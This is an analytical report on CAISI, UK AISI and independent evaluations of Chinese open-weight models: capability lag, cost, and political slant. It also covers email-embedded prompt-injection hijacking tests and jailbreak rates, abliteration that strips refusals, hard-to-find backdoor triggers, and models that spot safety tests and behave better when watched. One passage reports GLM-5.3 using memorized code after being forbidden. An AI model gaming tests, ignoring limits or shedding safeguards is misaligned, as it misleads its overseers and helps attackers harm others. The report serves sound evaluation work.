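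The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. From both results, UK AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

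The other figures come from outside government. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, used an index that combines cyber benchmarks. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average had been three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

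| Estimate | Model tested | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen tests | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | five domains | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | four domains | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber, both kinds of test | 4 to 7 months |
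| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | general | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these differences arise simply because the estimates cover different models from different months, and a lag is shortest just after a strong open-weight release. CAISI also compares China with the United States, whereas the others compare open-weight models with closed ones. This matters less because the leading open-weight models were Chinese. A figure can also change slightly depending on whether a model is dated by its announcement or by the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

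What is tested explains more of the difference between estimates of the gap. CAISI's measure put GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, and UK AISI measured a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks.

Even estimates on the same subject can't be placed on a single scale. UK AISI's short tasks put GLM-5.2 level with models from February 2026. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August announcement, Epoch AI's index puts that model at a level closed models had reached in January or February. GLM-5.3 can't be both much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and equal to it, so the two sets of tests must measure somewhat different skills.

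A single model's lag can also be quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart, GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Some of this error is probably common to all the models, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the ranges suggest. Still, a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

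The most reassuring agreement is between the two government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, which used different cyber tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. UK AISI's longer tests, however, gave a lower result. The lag on cyber in mid-2026 seems to be four to seven months. These figures don't explain the gap or show how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

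### What a solved task costs

In 2025 NIST listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had chosen a smaller American model for the comparison so that its performance would match V3.1's, as Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out.

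By May 2026 the cost advantage had mostly moved to DeepSeek. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and found V4 Pro cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and it left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. The 2025 figure was an average and the 2026 one is a count with a range, so comparing them shows the direction of the change but not its size.

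Prices per token explain part of the mixed result. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. For input the service had already stored, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price, which benefits an agent that keeps rereading a long transcript. DeepSeek's output was also 23 percent cheaper. The bill also depends on how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer.

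The choice of American model matters even more. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI instead compared open-weight models with the older closed models they matched on cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

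CAISI's comparison is more useful to a company choosing a model, because the company could have bought GPT-5.4 mini. That model scored 32 percent on CAISI's cyber exercises, the same as V4 Pro, so an American customer did not have to pay Opus prices for that level of skill. UK AISI's comparison better shows how quickly a given hacking ability becomes cheap.

CAISI gives every model the same number of weighted tokens, but a user with a fixed sum of money could let a cheap model work for much longer or make more attempts. Equal token budgets may therefore understate what V4 Pro can do for the price of an expensive American model.

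### Can anyone check a private benchmark?

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind rests partly on PortBench, a test nobody else can run. Outsiders cannot see its tasks, look for errors in its scoring or check whether it happens to favor American models. CAISI has also been instructed to promote American industry, which makes it harder to take the results on trust.

CAISI's main answer is contamination, meaning that a model may have seen a public benchmark's answers in training and score well by remembering them.

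Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. Pogorelec reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered. In separate tests Irregular forbade this, but the model repeatedly did it anyway. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't prevent this, because its memory of the code is stored in its weights.

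But Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so contamination can raise American scores as well as Chinese ones. Contamination could explain the difference between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight only if it helped V4 Pro more than its American rivals, and CAISI's table gives little sign of that. V4 Pro fell from 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, to 44 percent on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell from 73 to 41. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from middling ones, or both models may be contaminated to the same degree. These scores don't show which explanation is right.

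CAISI also responds that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This guards against running twenty tests and publishing the nine that make DeepSeek look worst. But CAISI could still have chosen tests that were likely to favor American models, and the set has changed between evaluations. In one chart, CAISI did select tests by result, comparing the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with tests from CAISI's own set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". The full table is the fairer comparison because it includes the near-ties in science and mathematics.

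Of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, the objection applies only to PortBench, which CAISI alone controls. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions and could check CAISI's scores, though CAISI notes that a few third parties may have seen these questions. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, about as much as on PortBench. Without PortBench, V4 Pro would therefore still look weaker than DeepSeek's report suggested, though the lag in months might change.

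CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would let other researchers build a similar test and see whether they get the same ranking. CAISI could also let UK AISI run the original tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would give the software results the kind of outside check that the cyber results already have.

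## How easily can the models be hijacked or misused?

CAISI also tests how easily outsiders can hijack a model and how easily its users can misuse it. DeepSeek's models did very badly on both kinds of test in 2025. In 2026 GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better, but it still helped build working cyberattacks. Some of the remaining gap between Chinese and American models probably comes from how developers release them, and an American open-weight model would be weaker for the same reason.

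### How the tests work

In a hijacking test, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarizing a day's email, in a simulated workspace. One of the messages contains an instruction from an imaginary attacker, and the tester counts how often the agent carries it out. CAISI ran an early test of this kind using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office and a bank. It attacked agents running on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to such attacks. It is therefore unlikely that CAISI designed the method to make Chinese models look bad.

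In a misuse test, the tester sends the model requests it ought to refuse, first plainly and then with a jailbreak. CAISI makes the malicious purpose of its cyber requests obvious, because a criminal and a company checking its own network may need the same code. This makes the right answer clear, but it also makes the test fairly easy to pass, and few criminals would state their purpose so openly.

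### DeepSeek's results in 2025

NIST announced that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

The ratio is so large partly because the American models rarely failed. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one task, in which the attacker wanted the user's two-factor login codes. R1 tried to send the codes in 37 percent of tests and the American models in 4 percent. Even 4 percent is not very safe, because an attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 90 percent against R1 (1 − 0.63^5) and about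 18 percent against the American models. After 50 attempts, the chance against the American models rises to 87 percent.

The gap was wider in absolute terms for misuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Ticong similarly reports that DeepSeek gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware 95 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. NIST's announcement doesn't give a figure for the same requests without a jailbreak, so it doesn't show how far DeepSeek had trained its models to refuse them.

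Lutnick took the evaluation as a warning about foreign AI in general, although CAISI had tested only one company's models.

### GLM-5.2 in 2026

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private hijacking test with made-up emails, calendars and documents. The test covered four attacker goals and three places to hide the malicious instruction. For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, CAISI chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on a practice set of scenarios, then measured that attack on a separate set. A real attacker would prepare in the same way, and the separate set avoids overstating the strength of an attack that did well in practice by luck. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

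Developers can train their models to ignore public attacks, so CAISI also ran software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This test is weaker evidence of how the models rank than the test with public attacks, because it used one attacker goal, one place to hide the attack and five runs of the search.

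The misuse results were mixed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious cyber requests, covering activities such as sabotage and evading defenses. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

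GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful technical tasks it was given without a stated bad purpose. CAISI tested it on ten ExploitBench tasks on attacking Chrome, with up to 300 messages for each. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about one time in 18. Even so, GLM-5.2 clearly helps with most work of this kind, and CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

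GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as much as a detailed correct one. The test therefore doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

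Other testers have judged the model more harshly. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's findings conflict less with CAISI's than they seem to, because GLM-5.2 apparently refuses harmful requests that sound criminal but complies with those that sound like engineering, so its score depends on which kind the tester sends. Claude's refusals would also block a defender who needs the same work done.

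There are signs that real attackers have little trouble getting past GLM-5.2's refusals. Within days of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to a GuidePoint Security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Forum talk is weak evidence, but hackers have a reason to keep trying until something works, whereas CAISI tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks.

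Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did worse in a test by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it is consistent with the SaferAI finding, and anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can try to repeat the tests on that model.

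A clean result on any of these tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing safety tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use, which could inflate American scores as much as Chinese ones.

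GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's collection, so the claim that Chinese models are insecure as a class is too broad. The claim is better supported for misuse, where every Chinese model that CAISI compared with American ones did worse in at least one respect. Outside testers found the safeguards weaker than CAISI did.

### Is the cause nationality or open release?

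CAISI's comparisons can't show why the Chinese models did worse. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all the Chinese models had open weights and ran without system-level safeguards, unlike the American ones, so the gap could be due to either of these differences or to where the models were developed.

The obvious remedy is to test an American open-weight model. CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation, but NIST's announcement gives only a combined misuse figure for the American reference models. If that 8 percent is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three models refused everything. That would be far below DeepSeek's 94 percent and would suggest that the main cause was how DeepSeek trained its models. But NIST doesn't say which models the average covers. A separate score for gpt-oss would be more informative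 than another comparison with a closed model.

Other hijacking results don't divide clearly by country. The figures below come from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a leaderboard for attacks hidden in documents.

| Model | Country | Weights | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | open | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | United States | closed | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | closed | 30% |
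| Kimi K2.5 | China | open | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | closed | 0% |

With 50 cases per model, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so models with similar rates could easily change order. But the gap between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 is too large to be chance, and both are Chinese open-weight models, so the developer seems to matter more than the country on this test.

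Closed American products can also fail badly against a skilled attacker. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws in an OpenAI agent product with a hijacking attack, and OpenAI reported that the combination worked about half the time. This rate isn't comparable with GLM-5.2's rate of zero, because CAISI built its attack for that one product, while GLM-5.2 was tested against public attacks. Nobody has published an attack on GLM-5.2 that took similar effort to build.

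CAISI tested downloaded weights, not Chinese developers' own services, which might be safer. The research group FAR.AI, however, attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service. According to *Security Stress Test*, three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject, and the jailbroken model remained almost as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding. Any filters on the service evidently did little against these attacks, so V4 Pro's weakness is not just a result of CAISI testing the downloaded weights.

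Z.ai describes a different approach from DeepSeek's. It says it gave GLM-5.3 systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training it to refuse, Baptista and Chen report. Critics say these safeguards are harder to enforce once people have downloaded the model. This is true of the screening and monitoring, which run on the provider's computers. An independent test of Z.ai's service would show whether the safeguards work there.

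The missing filters matter more for some kinds of attack than for others. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself wants protection from hijacking and can add its own filters, so CAISI's figures describe the model before those additions. The company also has no reason to weaken the model. Open weights let other people strengthen it too. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 into a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Open release is therefore a manageable problem for hijacking, and the quality of the developer's training matters a great deal.

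An attacker who misuses a model chooses how to run it, so they won't add a filter and can also remove its refusals. One method, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. If an attacker can pay that, it hardly matters whether the original model answered 8 percent or 94 percent of malicious requests. Refusals mainly deter people who lack the money or skill to remove them.

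This risk applies to any open-weight model, including gpt-oss. An attacker's gain depends mostly on how capable the model is, and the most capable open-weight models are currently Chinese. UK AISI likewise warns that today's best cyber abilities may become available "without the same safeguards", whoever releases them. If an American company published the weights of a stronger model, this part of the risk would come from the United States.

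In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Better refusals in the original model might not have prevented the breaches, since the attacker could have removed them or used another model.

### Hidden flaws

Backdoors, which CAISI's instructions also mention, are harder to detect than jailbreaks and hijackings, which are visible when they work. The House committees warn that the security of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. CAISI has apparently published no search for backdoors in a Chinese model, and its GLM-5.2 assessment includes no test for them.

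The closest thing to a published search is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when the prompt mentions a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. It wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution or an organization based in Taiwan. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and ran R1's weights directly so that no outside filter could interfere.

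Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. Cyber Daily reports that one Western model in the study had a similar rate of 16 percent. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. The increase is about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50 percent.

That one difference could be luck. Each description was tested with 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Among roughly 120 descriptions, one or two would probably look this much worse than the baseline by chance alone, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. The better evidence is that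 CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, as one would have predicted. If the differences were due to chance, the bad results would also have been spread among descriptions such as American retailers and European carmakers.

CrowdStrike used another language model to judge the code, and checked that model's scores against a human's on 85 answers. The judge identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time. If its mistakes were equally common on prompts with and without sensitive subjects, they would tend to hide a difference between the two groups and would be unlikely to create one.

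In a follow-up, CrowdStrike had R1 build a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site worked, but anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts without logging in. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the test, the site had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A website R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the full task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike used the model without a filter, so DeepSeek must have trained this behavior into the weights, intentionally or not. The two Western models whose results CrowdStrike published were also open, so the study is a cleaner comparison by nationality than CAISI's. The difference here does seem to come from Chinese training.

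CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it writes, a kind of spillover researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this hypothesis. The effect on a Tibetan organization would be the same as a weak backdoor's, even if nobody intended it.

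CrowdStrike found this flaw because it could guess the triggers. Someone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger nobody would guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 possible four-word sequences. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 300 years to try them all, assuming the trigger is four ordinary words.

A subtle flaw is hard to confirm even when the tester guesses the trigger correctly. If a trigger raised the rate of vulnerable code from 19 to 20 percent, a tester would need roughly 25,000 answers with the trigger and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. CrowdStrike collected about 30,000 answers from R1 across all its descriptions. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out only crude backdoors with obvious triggers, in American and Chinese models alike.

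Companies can protect themselves without finding the trigger. CrowdStrike advises them to test an AI agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on generic benchmarks. Companies can also review the code a model writes before running it, which would catch a missing login check whatever caused it.

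## Do the models repeat their government's views, and can that be measured?

The Chinese government openly polices whether Chinese models uphold "core socialist values", so few people dispute that the models lean toward official positions. It is harder to establish how far they lean, in which languages, and whether the slant remains when someone outside China runs the weights. CAISI published two measurements in 2025. Most independent studies find a slant in the same direction as CAISI did, but its measured size depends heavily on what the tester counts.

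### How Washington built its test

Officials at the US State and Commerce Departments were already grading Chinese models for political slant before the AI Action Plan told CAISI to do so. Reuters described a memo on this work in July 2025, in an article that Hong Kong's Standard carried as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. The officials asked models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1, standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether the model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. Chinese models' answers matched those talking points much more often than American models' answers did, for example by backing China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. On the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square and other sensitive subjects, R1's answers often praised Beijing's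 commitment to "stability and social harmony".

For its DeepSeek evaluation that September, CAISI used 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It asked them in both English and Chinese, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST credits academic institutions and other federal agencies with helping CAISI build its private benchmarks, but its announcement doesn't name the people who wrote these questions or graded the answers. Given the memo, the State Department was a likely partner.

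CAISI explained its scoring a little more in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Besides the questions, it has a set of "narrative flags", which are apparently the party claims that graders look for. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of talking points that its answers agree with. An answer that agreed with one of a question's eight flags would score 12.5 percent.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American reference models, but it did not give the underlying rates. Ticong reports them for one DeepSeek model, V3.1, which agreed with such narratives 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1 was at least four times as likely as the American models to repeat a party narrative in Chinese, but only about twice as likely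 in English. Even in Chinese, 88 percent of the time it did not repeat the narrative, which is hard to guess from the ratio alone.

The English difference might be due to chance. Ticong describes the rates as shares of responses. If that is right and CAISI asked each of its 190 questions once, 5 percent is 9 or 10 answers, compared with 4 to 6 for a typical American model. A gap that small could easily come from CAISI's choice of questions. On the same assumptions, the Chinese figures are about 23 answers compared with 4 to 6, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

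### The effect of language

Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. These scores can't be compared with V3.1's 5 and 12 percent, because CAISI added questions and narrative flags after testing V3.1.

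A company in Mexico or Egypt that built a product on Kimi K2 Thinking would apparently pass on very little of the model's slant to customers who write in Spanish or Arabic. Chinese speakers in Singapore, Taiwan or California would get much more of it.

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, found that language made hardly any difference. Its testers put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official lines as questions in Mandarin. The most likely explanation for the difference from CAISI's results is that these testers used the companies' chatbots, where a provider can add filters that work in any language, while CAISI ran the model weights itself. The choice of models and questions may also explain some of it.

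Slant also varies between versions of a model. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese. The original R1, built from V3, did so for 30 percent. The researchers found that R1-0528 gave more "template responses", which evade the question and read like statements by party representatives. The State and Commerce memo also described censorship increasing with each new version of the Chinese models.

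In August 2026 a former State Department AI official overstated this trend in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, writing that CAISI had found ideological alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model", in Mandarin, English and other languages. In CAISI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, released about five months after R1-0528, was equally censored in Chinese and less censored in English.

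Differences in wording can outweigh all of this when the test is only a handful of conversations. In late January 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested R1 and found that it repeated Beijing's positions. In the same weeks an experimenter got DeepSeek to contradict those positions on several sensitive topics, as the title of the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) suggests. The conflict puzzled the experimenter, but language models don't give the same answer every time, and a persistent questioner can often talk one into a position it would not otherwise state. A fixed list of questions, like CAISI's, avoids the effect of persistent questioning and, if it is long enough, reduces the effect of variation between answers.

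### Refusing, leaving out and asserting

A chatbot asked how many people died at Tiananmen Square might refuse to answer, write about China's economic progress instead, or say that nobody died. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Changing the subject makes it harder to notice that the question went unanswered, and the user may believe the false claim that nobody died.

CAISI's alignment score mainly measures whether a model repeats talking points. CAISI labels higher scores "more censored", but a model that refused every question would score zero because it would agree with no talking points. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by training it to say less. Such refusals would have shown up in the memo's separate engagement score.

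Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for the other two. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organization that archives articles Chinese authorities have suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the reasoning with the answer.

Outright refusals were rare. DeepSeek's service blocked four prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank reply to eight more, which makes 12 topics, or 1.9 percent. To find omissions, the researchers counted how many of the words in the topic appeared at each stage:

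relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

For 72 topics, about 11 percent, the score was zero, meaning that R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but left all of the topic's keywords out of its answer. This happened most with the legal system, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment. Most of the 72 involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Qiu and colleagues point out that Chinese censors treat social media similarly, tolerating much criticism while removing posts that might lead to street protests.

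The comparison group is the weak part of this result because it included only 20 harmless topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The researchers found no omissions among them, but if R1 dropped 11 percent of all topics, sensitive or not, a sample of 20 would still show none about one time in eleven. The full range of relevance scores is better evidence, since scores were significantly lower for sensitive topics. Matching keywords is also crude, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words in the prompt.

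Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered without interference. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 as a prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's actual answers, while R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*. The researchers interpreted this as suppression with a small amount of propaganda. But the words missing from R1's answers also include "comment", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which someone might use when marking an essay, so V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning it was shown instead of answering the original question.

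Chinese models can also repeat the Chinese Communist Party's messaging when the question has nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an experiment with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the party's messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes dropping the country in question altogether. An evaluation made up of questions about China, like CAISI's, would miss this. The problem also makes the models less useful to anyone asking about, say, minority rights in Hungary, whatever they think of Beijing.

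### Is the slant in the weights or in the service?

A company that downloads a Chinese model wants to know whether it will still repeat the Chinese government's views. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) found a clear difference between R1 served by DeepSeek and R1 served by Amazon.

Their method does not require anyone to decide which answers are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and the researchers put them to eight models or versions of models. Software then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the distance between them is small. For question q, the deviation of model M is its average distance from the other seven:

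δ(q, M) = (1/7) × the sum of the distances between M's answer and each other model's answer.

The model's score is the average of δ over all the questions. As a second measure, the researchers had another language model grade every answer on a scale from factual to censored, and compared each model's grade with the median of the others.

DeepSeek's own R1 stood out on both measures, but the Amazon-hosted R1 did not. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, no model differed significantly from the rest, so R1's answers are not unusual on every topic. The researchers also retrained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude. The more DeepSeek answers the mixture contained, the higher the model scored, which is good evidence that the method works as intended.

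This result and CAISI's can both be true, even though CAISI found party narratives in weights that it ran itself. The software that Arbabi and Kerschbaum used to compare meanings is built for English, so they almost certainly asked in English, where CAISI also found little difference. An answer that repeats one party claim in an otherwise ordinary essay would also barely change its vector. And DeepSeek may have been serving a different version of R1 from the one Amazon hosted. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, which shows that some of the censorship is in the weights, and DeepSeek's service seems to add more.

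Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for the slant inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as long lists of numbers. The researchers took 100 million matched pairs of these lists from two models and trained a program called a crosscoder to rebuild each list from a few patterns, or "features", in a set of 131,072. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea. The researchers reserved some features for each model alone, so that these would tend to capture whatever was peculiar to that model.

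Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. They then "steered" the model by adding the feature to its internal numbers, or subtracting it, as the model wrote. This increased or decreased censorship and pro-government answers on sensitive Chinese topics. In a second comparison, they found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had made that model by retraining Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Alibaba's model.

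Steering is strong evidence that the feature causes the behavior, because the behavior changed when the researchers changed the feature. It doesn't show how often the feature affects ordinary answers, and both Chinese models were far smaller than the ones CAISI evaluates. The result suggests that a developer with the weights and some expertise could reduce the slant, though this may be difficult in practice. According to *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the official guidance embedded in them.

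### Who decides what is inaccurate?

NIST counted narratives that were "inaccurate and misleading", which requires someone to judge what is accurate. This is not very hard for some claims. For example, the Chinese army killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that denies it is wrong, whichever government points it out.

Claims about the South China Sea are harder to judge. An international tribunal rejected many of China's maritime claims in 2016, but it did not rule on who owns the islands, and the United States takes no position on that. A model that calls the islands Chinese is taking a side in a dispute, which is a different fault from stating a falsehood. Praise for "social harmony" is harder still because it is too vague to be true or false. Some talking points are largely true, such as those about China's reduction of extreme poverty. In its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation,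 CAISI counted agreement with "CCP talking points" and no longer specified that they had to be inaccurate. If its list includes true claims, a model that answered accurately would score above zero.

A grader can check whether an answer agrees with Beijing's position by comparing it with what Chinese officials have published, without judging whether the answer is true. A US agency can do that about as well as anyone, provided others can see the list of positions and a sample of graded answers. CAISI's label of "alignment" fits this narrower task. Once the government adds that the positions are false, it is acting as a party to the argument. The Commerce Secretary's comment that the DeepSeek results show American AI "dominates" will not have reassured readers in other countries.

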